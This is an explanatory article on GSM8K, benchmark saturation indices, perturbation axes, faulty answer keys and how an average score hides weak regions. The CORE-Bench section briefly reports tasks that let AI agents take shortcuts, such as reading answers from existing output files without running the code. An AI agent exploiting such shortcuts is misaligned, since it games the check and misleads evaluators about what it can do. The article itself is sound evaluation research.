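# Benchmark saturation and hidden fragility in language-model reasoning

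## GSM8K and the ways a word problem can be made harder

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, plus a scoring rule. Developers compare language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by running them on shared benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that the scores also guide deployment decisions and inform regulation.

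GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a benchmark of school word problems that was for several years a main measure of mathematical reasoning in language models. The best models now solve nearly all of it, so it has become saturated, meaning roughly that the top scores are too close together near the maximum to distinguish the models. Yet models with high GSM8K scores have failed on problems of the same kind that are longer or include extra information.

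### Construction and scoring

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wanted problems that were difficult but not impossible for the models of the day. They collected a thousand problems from freelancers, then hired the data-labelling company Surge AI to produce the rest. Writers could borrow ideas from questions generated by the language model GPT-3, but they were told not to reuse a setting or a template. The team computed similarity scores between problems to catch repeats.

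Other workers then solved every problem. Where their answer differed from the original, the team fixed or discarded the problem. In a second check on a smaller subset, answers still differed on 1.7% of problems. The team used that figure as its estimate of the share of problems with serious errors or ambiguities.

The paper gives the total as 8,500 problems. The files in use contain slightly more. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and most of the test problems need two to four, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). In one example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. The solver has to know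 that a dozen is twelve, but no problem requires math beyond early algebra.

Only the final number counts. Accuracy is the share of test items whose final answer is correct, and *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) gives it as a formula:

accuracy = 100 × (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₃₁₉) / 1319

Here b is 1 if the model answers the item correctly and 0 otherwise, so a single item moves the score by about 0.08 percentage points. In practice, a short program marks the answers. The one in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) takes the last number in the model's text and requires it to match the answer key exactly. A model that gives the right answer and then adds a remark containing another number would lose the point.

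A wrong derivation can also end in the right number. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems for which a program can check every intermediate step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. This figure comes from small models tested beyond the range of their training and does not carry over to GSM8K, but it shows that accuracy on final answers does not measure whether the reasoning is valid.

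### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The first results were low. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on the GSM8K training problems. It scored 20.6% when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when it gave the answer directly. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are now called chain of thought. A calculator evaluated any expression the models wrote in the right format.

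A better system generated 100 candidate solutions per problem and used a second model, the verifier, to choose among them. In the post announcing the dataset, OpenAI reported that this system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, naively by their own description, that reaching 80% by fine-tuning alone would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, tens of thousands of times the size of the largest GPT-3.

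Better prompting came first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed eight worked examples before each question, with no additional training. This more than doubled the GSM8K score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, raising it above that of GPT-3 with a verifier. Small models did not benefit from the same examples. Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) raised scores by as much as 17.9 percentage points by sampling many solutions and keeping the most common answer.

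OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave GPT-4's score on GSM8K as 92.0%, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5 and 87.3% for the best earlier system with training specific to the benchmark. OpenAI noted beside the score that GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set. Training on these problems, which are in the same style as the test items, is permitted. It differs from contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suspicion of contamination grew as GSM8K spread across the web, and it led Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) to commission a fresh set of problems in the same style for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

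By September 2024, OpenAI no longer considered GSM8K informative about its best systems. Its o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, describes GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark as "no longer effective at differentiating models". Scale AI, a data company, has marked its leaderboard of GSM8K-style problems as deprecated since January 2025.

Scores for later models come mostly from sites that collect them, which do not always record the test conditions. CodeSOTA lists Llama 3 405B at 96.8% in July 2024, Claude Opus 4.5 at 98.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99%. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since one developer may score a single attempt at each problem and another a majority vote over many attempts. High scores no longer require a large model. As of November 2026, LLM Reference quotes a figure of 96.06% from the developer PrismML for a compressed model with 27 billion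 parameters.

In 2026, GSM8K therefore provides little new information about the strongest models. Researchers still use it to check small and experimental models, such as the diffusion models in *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling*, and adapt its problems to make harder tests.

### One problem and seven variants

Take a problem that would fit into GSM8K:

*A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. The teachers hand out 50 pencils. How many pencils remain?*

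The solution is 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 − 50 = 22. It has two operations, and its depth is also two because the subtraction uses the product. Each row below modifies the original problem separately.

| What changes | Change to the text | Calculation | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of dependent steps | Two classrooms share the remaining pencils equally. How many does each get? | (6 × 12 − 50) ÷ 2 = 11 | 3 | 3 |
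| Parallel sub-results | Each of 5 teachers hands out 10 pencils. | 6 × 12 − 5 × 10 = 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Number of operations | Each of 5 teachers hands out 10 pencils, and two classrooms share the rest equally. How many does each get? | (6 × 12 − 5 × 10) ÷ 2 = 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Size of the numbers | The school buys 648 boxes of 144 pencils, and the teachers hand out 50,735. | 648 × 144 − 50,735 = 42,577 | 2 | 2 |
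| Distractor | Each box costs $3. | 6 × 12 − 50 = 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of context | Four paragraphs about the school's garden come first. | 6 × 12 − 50 = 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Order of the premises | The teachers hand out 50 pencils. These come from 6 boxes of 12 that the school has bought. | 6 × 12 − 50 = 22 | 2 | 2 |

Adding steps to a chain makes a problem harder in a different way from adding independent results that must be combined. If two classrooms share the remainder, each result feeds straight into the next step. If five teachers hand out ten pencils each, the solver has to work out 72 and 50 separately and remember one while computing the other. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) defines this distinction by representing a solution as a tree, with the stated facts as leaves and the answer at the root. Depth is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf, and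 width is the number of leaves. A problem is linear if no step combines two derived results and nonlinear otherwise, so the version with five teachers is nonlinear.

Adding operations to a problem changes its tree. If every operation takes two inputs, a tree with *o* operations has *o* + 1 leaves, and its depth can be anywhere from log₂(*o* + 1), rounded up, to *o*. Six operations can form a chain of depth six or a compact tree of depth three. A researcher studying the operation count therefore needs a fixed rule for the tree's shape. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses such a rule for its test set, GSM-AB. The rule sets aside the last operation, divides the others as evenly as possible between the two branches, and repeats this in each branch.

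Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a word problem harder without changing the plan for solving it. A problem with 648 boxes needs the same multiplication and then subtraction as one with 6 boxes, but the multiplication now takes many digit-by-digit steps in which a carry can go wrong. A model can reach a wrong answer by miscalculating or by following the wrong plan, even if its arithmetic is correct. Wei and colleagues found both kinds of error in 50 wrong solutions by Google's LaMDA model. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right apart from a minor slip, such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. *PAL* (2022) separates the two sources of error on GSM-Hard, an early variant of GSM8K with larger numbers, by having the model write a short Python program and leaving the calculation to the computer.

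A distractor is information added to a problem that does not affect the right answer. The price of a box is a clear example, since no sensible reader would subtract dollars from pencils. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a subtler kind. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190, but the models they quote subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Such distractors need care, because if a reasonable reader could think the remark is relevant, the problem tests interpretation more than arithmetic. Lengthening the context can also add irrelevant information, as the paragraphs about the garden do. To test the effect of length separately, a tester can add only text without numbers, so that the number of irrelevant quantities stays fixed.

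Each of these seven changes is a structural axis, meaning a way of making a problem harder that can be varied by itself if the tester fixes a rule for everything else. Number size counts as a structural axis even though it does not change the problem's logic. The generator behind iGSM, for example, controls several axes. It sets the number of necessary operations, limits the number of stated quantities, puts the sentences in random order and includes some that the question does not need. It does all arithmetic modulo 23, so no quantity exceeds 22 and large numbers cannot distort the result.

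A cell is one combination of levels on two or more axes. GSM-AB has four levels of number size (three to six digits) and five levels of operation count (two to six), giving 20 cells of 100 problems each. It uses the same problem structures at every number size, so a difference in accuracy between three and six digits cannot come from a different mix of structures. The corner cell, with six-digit numbers and six operations, has the highest level on both axes.

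### Changes that add work and changes that do not

A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item that tests whether the model still answers correctly. Some perturbations should leave the difficulty unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates to make perturbations of this kind. In one problem, Sophie counts toys for her nephew, and the template can change her name, replace the nephew with a cousin or brother, and vary the numbers of blocks and stuffed animals. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not add difficulty. Whether they kept them close enough is disputed, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) measures the effect of large numbers separately from the effect of rewriting.

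Other perturbations add steps, sometimes more than they appear to. In another problem from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost 6 + 25 = $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes makes the bill 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 and raises the number of operations from four to seven. A further clause gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, which adds a comparison as well as a calculation and lowers the bill to $18. They acknowledge that the number of clauses is a rough measure of difficulty.

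Failures on the two kinds of perturbation need different explanations. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem but fails when the school becomes a hospital and the pencils become bandages. The calculation is still 6 × 12 − 50, so weak arithmetic is an unlikely cause. The model may have relied on the original wording, perhaps because the problem was in its training data. It may also have failed by chance, as a model that solves such problems nine times in ten sometimes will. Distinguishing these explanations takes many items and a statistical test.

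A failure on a problem with 648 boxes, or on a chain of ten operations, is weaker evidence that the model solved the original problem by an unsound method. People who understand multiplication also make mistakes in long calculations. If a model gets each operation right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve 96% of two-step problems but only 82% of ten-step problems. Such a drop shows a limit on how much work the model can do reliably, but the model may still use a sound method on the short problems.

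Distractors, long context and reordered premises make a word problem harder without changing the arithmetic. The solver may have to read more text, pick out the relevant facts, or put them in a usable order. A model that fails on these problems may calculate well but have trouble selecting the facts it needs.

GSM8K covers only a small part of this space, with mostly two to four steps and numbers suited to a schoolchild. A score near 100% measures performance on that part. The score should stay almost the same on problems with new names, and a clear drop there would need explaining. It doesn't measure performance on problems with six-digit numbers and six operations, where two models with the same GSM8K score could differ widely. Only tests on the harder variants, separately and in combination, can show how much a near-perfect score on the original problems implies about them.

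## When a benchmark stops separating the best models

The GSM8K scores quoted above for Claude Opus 4.5 (98.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (99%) differ by about five problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to luck. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. GSM8K took about three, counting from its release in 2021 to September 2024, when OpenAI said it no longer differentiated models.

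### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and the best score is near the ceiling, the highest score the test allows in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new type of model appears. In their conference slides, the team gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example.

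This definition does not depend on human performance. Models can score above humans on a test and still differ measurably from each other, and reliable human scores are often unavailable.

The ceiling is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how many items in a large test have a wrong or disputable answer. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in. This puts the best model at the ceiling by construction, so the second condition is always met, and their index in effect measures how tightly the top scores cluster. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 out of 1 even though its top models score only about 79%. The team describes this case as stagnation.

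### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. If a tester drew many test sets of the same size from the same pool of problems, a model's score would vary from one set to the next. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, it is

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

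In the usual formula, the number under the fraction line is the number of test items, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues replace it with an "effective" size, n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of the number of items. The remaining steps combine the errors of the two scores, divide the gap by the result, and convert the ratio to a number between 0 and 1:

SE_gap = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

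index = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls quickly towards 0. The team labels values below 0.01 very low, values up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

On a test with 1,319 items, like GSM8K, the best model might score 97% and the fifth-best 95%. The table shows the result using the effective size and the full number of items.

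| | Effective size | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| n_eff | 36.3 | 1,319 |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.6 points | 0.76 points |
| R | 0.44 | 2.62 |
| Index | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Label | High saturation | Very low saturation |

One choice in the formula determines whether the same two scores put the benchmark near one end of the scale or at the other.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter across their 60 benchmarks. When they used the full test size instead of its square root, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. When they ignored test size, 23.3% did. Even comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth changed about half of the labels. Most labels that changed moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but whether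 a benchmark is labelled "highly saturated" depends heavily on the settings.

The team uses the square root because test sizes in the sample run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full size, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. The full size also calls for caution because the best and fifth-best scores are extremes, so some gap between them is inevitable. If five equally good models took a test and made independent errors, the gap between the highest and lowest score would average about 1.6 standard errors. An R of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.08, which counts as "low saturation" even though the models don't differ in skill.

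The square root overcorrects. Akhtar and colleagues follow the common convention that two scores differ reliably if the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With a top score of 97% and the effective size, the fifth model would have to fall to about 84% to cross that threshold. That is some 170 additional wrong answers, too many to call the two models equally good. With the full size, a fall to about 95.5% is enough. The same problem appears in the team's own results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They label the benchmark "low saturation", and its top five models span 11.4 points, but R is only 1.23, so those models still don't differ reliably by the 1.96 criterion.

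The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one model beats another. A comparison of two particular models should use the full number of items, and it is better still to compare their results problem by problem, since both answered the same questions. Suppose the 97% model misses 40 problems and the 95% model misses 66, with 30 in common. They disagree on 46 problems, and the better model is right on 36 of those. That result is 3.8 standard errors from an even split, which is stronger evidence than the 2.6 in the table.

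The two GSM8K scores at the start of this section differ by 0.4 points, which is 0.9 standard errors with the full size and 0.2 with the effective size. With either size, the gap is much too small to separate the two models.

### Which benchmarks saturate

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They selected 60 text-based benchmarks, including GSM8K. Most appeared in at least five of the documents, and they added the rest to fill gaps. For each benchmark, they recorded the top five scores from a public leaderboard, along with properties such as age, size and question format.

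Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These labels, and therefore the count of 29, would change with the settings discussed above. The count includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, so it does not mean that models have nearly perfect scores on half of all benchmarks.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of those released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the properties. The team suggests that developers keep optimizing against a fixed test until the leading models' scores converge, but acknowledges that its data cannot establish the cause.

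Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of this result follows from the formula. If the test in the example above had four times as many items and the scores stayed at 97% and 95%, the index would drop from 0.83 to 0.68 and the label would change from high to moderate. The association reflects a real gain in precision from having more items, but it cannot show that larger tests remain difficult for longer as models improve.

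Several supposed safeguards made no measurable difference:

- Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones.
- Tests with open-ended answers did no better than those with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the two groups were similar in age.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

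The result for private test sets is the most surprising, because secrecy should prevent contamination. It is also the least certain, since a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed in a sample of fewer than ten private benchmarks. Even a private test that prevents contamination can saturate if models become good at the task.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. GSM8K, which freelancers and contract workers wrote, had no such advantage.

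### Wrong answer keys

Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. An error in the answer key lowers the score a perfect model can get, because its correct answer is marked wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of GSM8K problems had serious errors or ambiguities, which would be about 22 of the 1,319 test problems. A perfect solver that lost all of these would score 98.3%. Both scores quoted at the start of this section are higher, so either the true ceiling is also higher or the models are gaining points they should not. The ceiling could be higher because the estimate came from a small subset and counted ambiguous problems, on which a solver may still give the expected answer. A model could also gain undeserved points by reproducing a wrong answer it saw in training.

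Faulty items cap the score and also hide differences between good models. Suppose 20 of the 1,319 answer keys are wrong, and two models solve all 20 of those problems correctly but get no credit. On the other 1,299, one model makes 3 mistakes and the other makes 15. Their recorded error counts are then 23 and 35, so a model that makes five times as many mistakes appears to make only about 1.5 times as many.

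| | Model A | Model B | Gap in standard errors (full size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the faulty items | 23 marked wrong, 98.3% | 35 marked wrong, 97.3% | 1.6 |
| Without them | 3 marked wrong, 99.8% | 15 marked wrong, 98.8% | 2.8 |

The models are 12 problems apart whether or not the faulty items are counted. Including those items makes the models statistically indistinguishable, with seemingly similar error rates, but removing them shows that model B makes five times as many mistakes. When scores are near the maximum, a few wrong answer keys can make a test look saturated even though it could still separate the models.

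In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many label errors and ambiguities as possible. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, and the cleaned GSM8K is known as GSM8K-Platinum. On the revised tests, the leading models of early 2025 still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary word problems. The team also found types of problem on which these models failed consistently. Some of the last few missing points were therefore real failures, though before the cleaning an observer could have put them all down to bad answer keys.

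Scoring errors can also make results level off well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Its scores levelled off partly because some tests rejected working solutions, a flaw OpenAI found in many of the tasks that models often failed.

### The top few models and all the others

A benchmark that can't rank the best five models may still separate them from weaker ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that people often confuse ceiling saturation, where the strongest two or three models score about 95% or higher, with discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. They think only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. They compare a benchmark to a school exam, which may still be a good one if a few students get top marks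 but reveals little about ability if nearly everyone does.

Their own benchmark, ProofGrid, asks models to write, check and complete logical proofs, which a program then verifies step by step. They compare it with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | MATH-500 | A ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

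On MATH-500, the three models score within 3.9 points of each other, and DeepSeek 3.1 is half a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the proof task, Gemini leads by 45 points. Gemini is almost at the ceiling on that task, but the task still separates the models very well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou picked it at random from their suite, but they designed the suite to spread models out, and writing formal proofs is a different skill from finding a numerical answer. Models can therefore score close together on one test and far apart on a related one, but this comparison doesn't show which test better predicts performance on ordinary word problems.

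MATH-500 also illustrates the difference between the two conditions. Its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, and the benchmark's index is 0.92. GPT-4.1's score of 87.6% is more than ten points below all five. Even allowing for differences in how the models were run, MATH-500 can separate GPT-4.1 from the top five, but it can't separate those five from each other.

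GSM8K clearly has ceiling saturation. It probably also has discriminative saturation among current commercial models, since even a compressed model with 27 billion parameters now scores about 96%. Small experimental models get a much wider range of scores, so researchers who train them can still use the benchmark to tell them apart.

### When saturation means mastery

Saturation need not be a defect. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that the models have mastered that skill. The fact that all calculators get full marks on a multiplication-table test is no reason to make the test harder. On this view, GSM8K has served its purpose, and replacing it with harder problems would measure a different skill.

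Some evidence supports this reading. Small changes in the test setup often shift a model's score, which suggests that the model's grasp of the task is unsteady. Akhtar and colleagues cite a parallel paper by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues (2026), *Robustness as an emergent property of task performance*, which found much less of this brittleness on saturated benchmarks. If near-perfect scores usually came from shallow tricks, one would expect more brittleness on those benchmarks.

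In the platinum benchmark results, models from early 2025 were near the ceiling but still made consistent mistakes on elementary problems, which suggests that their high scores did not show mastery. A single overall score can also hide a type of problem on which a model does badly, and contamination can raise the score without any gain in skill.

The GSM8K scores are good evidence of mastery of problems of similar length and style, but not of arithmetic reasoning in general. Akhtar and colleagues say in their slides that the danger is greatest when a benchmark with known validity problems saturates, because people may then believe that a question about capability has been settled. They see a particular risk in regulation, where official lists of benchmarks often can't keep up with saturation.

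### What CORE-Bench still measured after its scores saturated

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually retire it and build a harder one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something else with CORE-Bench Hard. This benchmark tests whether AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data without detailed instructions.

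Once agents were scoring near the ceiling, the team read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answer keys and tasks with no solution. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing output file without running the code. These flaws became visible at saturation because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into them.

Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high without the shortcuts. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38. The team also tested agents on 19 other tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, fields that CORE-Bench Hard does not cover. Most of these tasks came from a pool written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard. The top five agents again scored close to the maximum, with no statistically significant differences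 between them. Both results suggest that the agents had mastered this kind of task rather than learned test-specific tricks, although even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

Other differences were large. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, but 51.3% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent, at the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, so that scaffold was not simply a bad one. A near-ceiling score on this benchmark therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold, and is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other software.

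The team also measured whether agents help people, which an accuracy score for agents working alone does not measure. In a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results as people who worked alone. The real benefit may be larger, because a fifth of the solo attempts were unfinished at the three-hour limit.

Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance, so a user could not have relied on it to decide which results to check. The more accurate agents were also more consistent from run to run, though five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

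Repeated runs would be just as informative on GSM8K. A model that scores 97% may fail on the same 40 problems every time, or it may have a 3% chance of failing on each problem. A single run gives the same score in both cases, but in the first the model cannot handle something about those 40 problems.

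## How an average score hides a weak region

A model that scores 97% on GSM8K misses about 40 problems. Those problems may have nothing in common, or they may all need a long chain of steps. The overall score can't show which, because it averages over every kind of problem in the test.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose a tester sorts the problems into cells, so that each problem belongs to exactly one. If w_c is the share of the test's problems in cell c, and a_c is the model's accuracy on them, the overall accuracy is a sum over all cells:

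A = Σ w_c × a_c

A model that solves 99% of the problems in cells that make up 98% of the test, and none in the remaining 2%, has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.97. A model that is right 97% of the time in every cell gets almost the same score.

Each cell affects the overall score in proportion to its share of the problems. If the first model improved from 0% to 50% in its weak cell, its overall score would rise by one point. The shares also depend on which problems the test's writers chose to include, and a user may have a different mix. If half of a user's problems were of the kind the model can't solve, its accuracy for that user would be about 50%.

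The formula also gives the lowest accuracy a cell can have for a given score. In the worst case, all the errors fall in one cell and the model makes none elsewhere, so

a_c ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / w_c

If the cell's share is at most 1 − A, its accuracy could be zero. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, counted the steps in the reference solutions to GSM8K's test problems. Their counts give real shares for the formula. The last column below assumes a score of 97%, or 40 errors.

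| Steps in the solution | Problems | Share of the test | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 24.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 370 | 28.1% | 89% |
| 4 | 298 | 22.6% | 87% |
| 5 | 174 | 13.2% | 77% |
| 6 | 88 | 6.7% | 55% |
| 7 | 40 | 3.0% | 0% |
| 8 or more | 23 | 1.7% | 0% |

A model that failed all 23 problems with eight or more steps and solved all the others would score 98.3%. As calculated earlier, a perfect solver that is marked wrong on every faulty item would get the same score, so readers can't distinguish the two from the total.

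### Accuracy by number of steps

Real models lose accuracy on longer problems, though less drastically than in these worst cases. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, tested three small models on GSM8K: Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Qwen 2.5-7B. They grouped the problems by the number of calculations marked in each reference solution. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell from 91.2% on problems with one or two calculations to 66.7% on those with seven or more.

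The overall average was about 86%. Problems with seven or more steps make up 4.8% of the test by the table's counts, so leaving them out would raise that average by only about one point.

Weaker reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. Galeone and colleagues required each response to be valid JSON, a format that other software can read, and counted a correct number in the wrong format as an error. Without formatting instructions, the models found the right number in 77% to 85% of cases but never produced valid JSON. The figures by step count come from runs with prompts that another model had improved by trial and error, and these prompts removed most of the formatting failures. A longer solution still has more places where a formatting mistake can occur, and a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per response may have cut some solutions short.

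*RetroThinker* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for models that work with speech. So few problems had six or more steps that the team merged them into one group, where accuracy was near zero. A new training method raised accuracy from 23.1% to 37.9% on three-step problems and from 12.8% to 25.2% on four-step problems. At five steps and above, the gains were smaller and within the margin of error.

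None of these models is near the ceiling, so their results can't show where a current leading model is weak. A model that scores 99% makes about 13 errors, too few to estimate error rates reliably for seven groups. A tester would need more problems of each length.

### Problems that are hard in several ways at once

GSM8K has some problems at each step count up to nine, but problems that combine several difficult features are much rarer. Suppose that 10% of the problems have many operations, 10% have large numbers and 10% contain a distractor, and that these features occur independently. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the problems would have all three, or about one in a test of 1,319. The test would have a 27% chance of containing none.

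A model that solves every problem in such a small cell may still have a high error rate there. If errors are independent and occur at rate p, the chance of no failures in n problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the error rate were higher than that, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

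The approximation breaks down for very small n, so the last column of this table uses the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| The problem is hard on | Expected number in 1,319 | Points lost if the model fails them all | Error rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| one given axis | 132 | 10 | 2.2% |
| two given axes | 13 | 1 | 21% |
| three given axes | 1 | 0.1 | 95% |

The three-axis cell contains only one problem, which is too few to estimate a model's accuracy there. A model that fails on 95% of such problems could still answer this one correctly, and a wrong answer would lower the overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

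Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful output in 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful output could still be 0.57%.

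The usual error bars would conceal this uncertainty. The standard error is zero for a score of 100%, however few problems there are, so one correct answer out of one would appear as 100% with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the standard error for small samples, partly for this reason.

To show that the error rate in the three-axis cell is below 1%, a tester would need to see the model solve about 300 such problems without a failure. A test with the same mix as in this example would need 300,000 problems to include that many. Writing problems specifically for the cell, as grid experiments do, takes far less work.

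The estimate of one problem assumes that the three features are independent. If long problems also tend to have large numbers, the cell holds more problems. Suppose 40% of the problems with many operations also have large numbers, and 40% of those contain a distractor. The cell then holds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6% of the test, or 21 problems, and a perfect score on them would put an upper bound of about 13% on the error rate. At the extreme, the same 132 problems could be hard on all three axes. But if the features nearly always occur together, the tester can't tell which of them causes a failure.

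The axes could also be negatively correlated. An author who writes a long problem for schoolchildren may keep the numbers small to compensate, which would leave the cell for long problems with large numbers empty. Multiplying the shares from each axis therefore gives only a rough estimate, so a tester has to count the problems in the cell.

### Weak regions outside the planned axes

A tester can only sort problems by features someone has thought to record. In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) instead used an algorithm to cluster reasoning steps by meaning. The steps were sentences from gpt-3.5-turbo's solutions to 1,000 GSM8K training problems, of which it answered 84.9% correctly. After gpt-4o-mini labelled the clusters, Parupudi defined each cluster's correctness rate as the percentage of its sentences that came from solutions with a correct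 final answer.

The rates ranged from 100% for a cluster about the total cost of items to 0% for one about combinations with restrictions. A cluster about ages reached 46.2%, and one about substituting and simplifying equations reached 27.3%. The NeurIPS 2025 workshop version of *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* adds a second tested model, gpt-4o-mini, and two other sets of word problems, and describes the same contrast.

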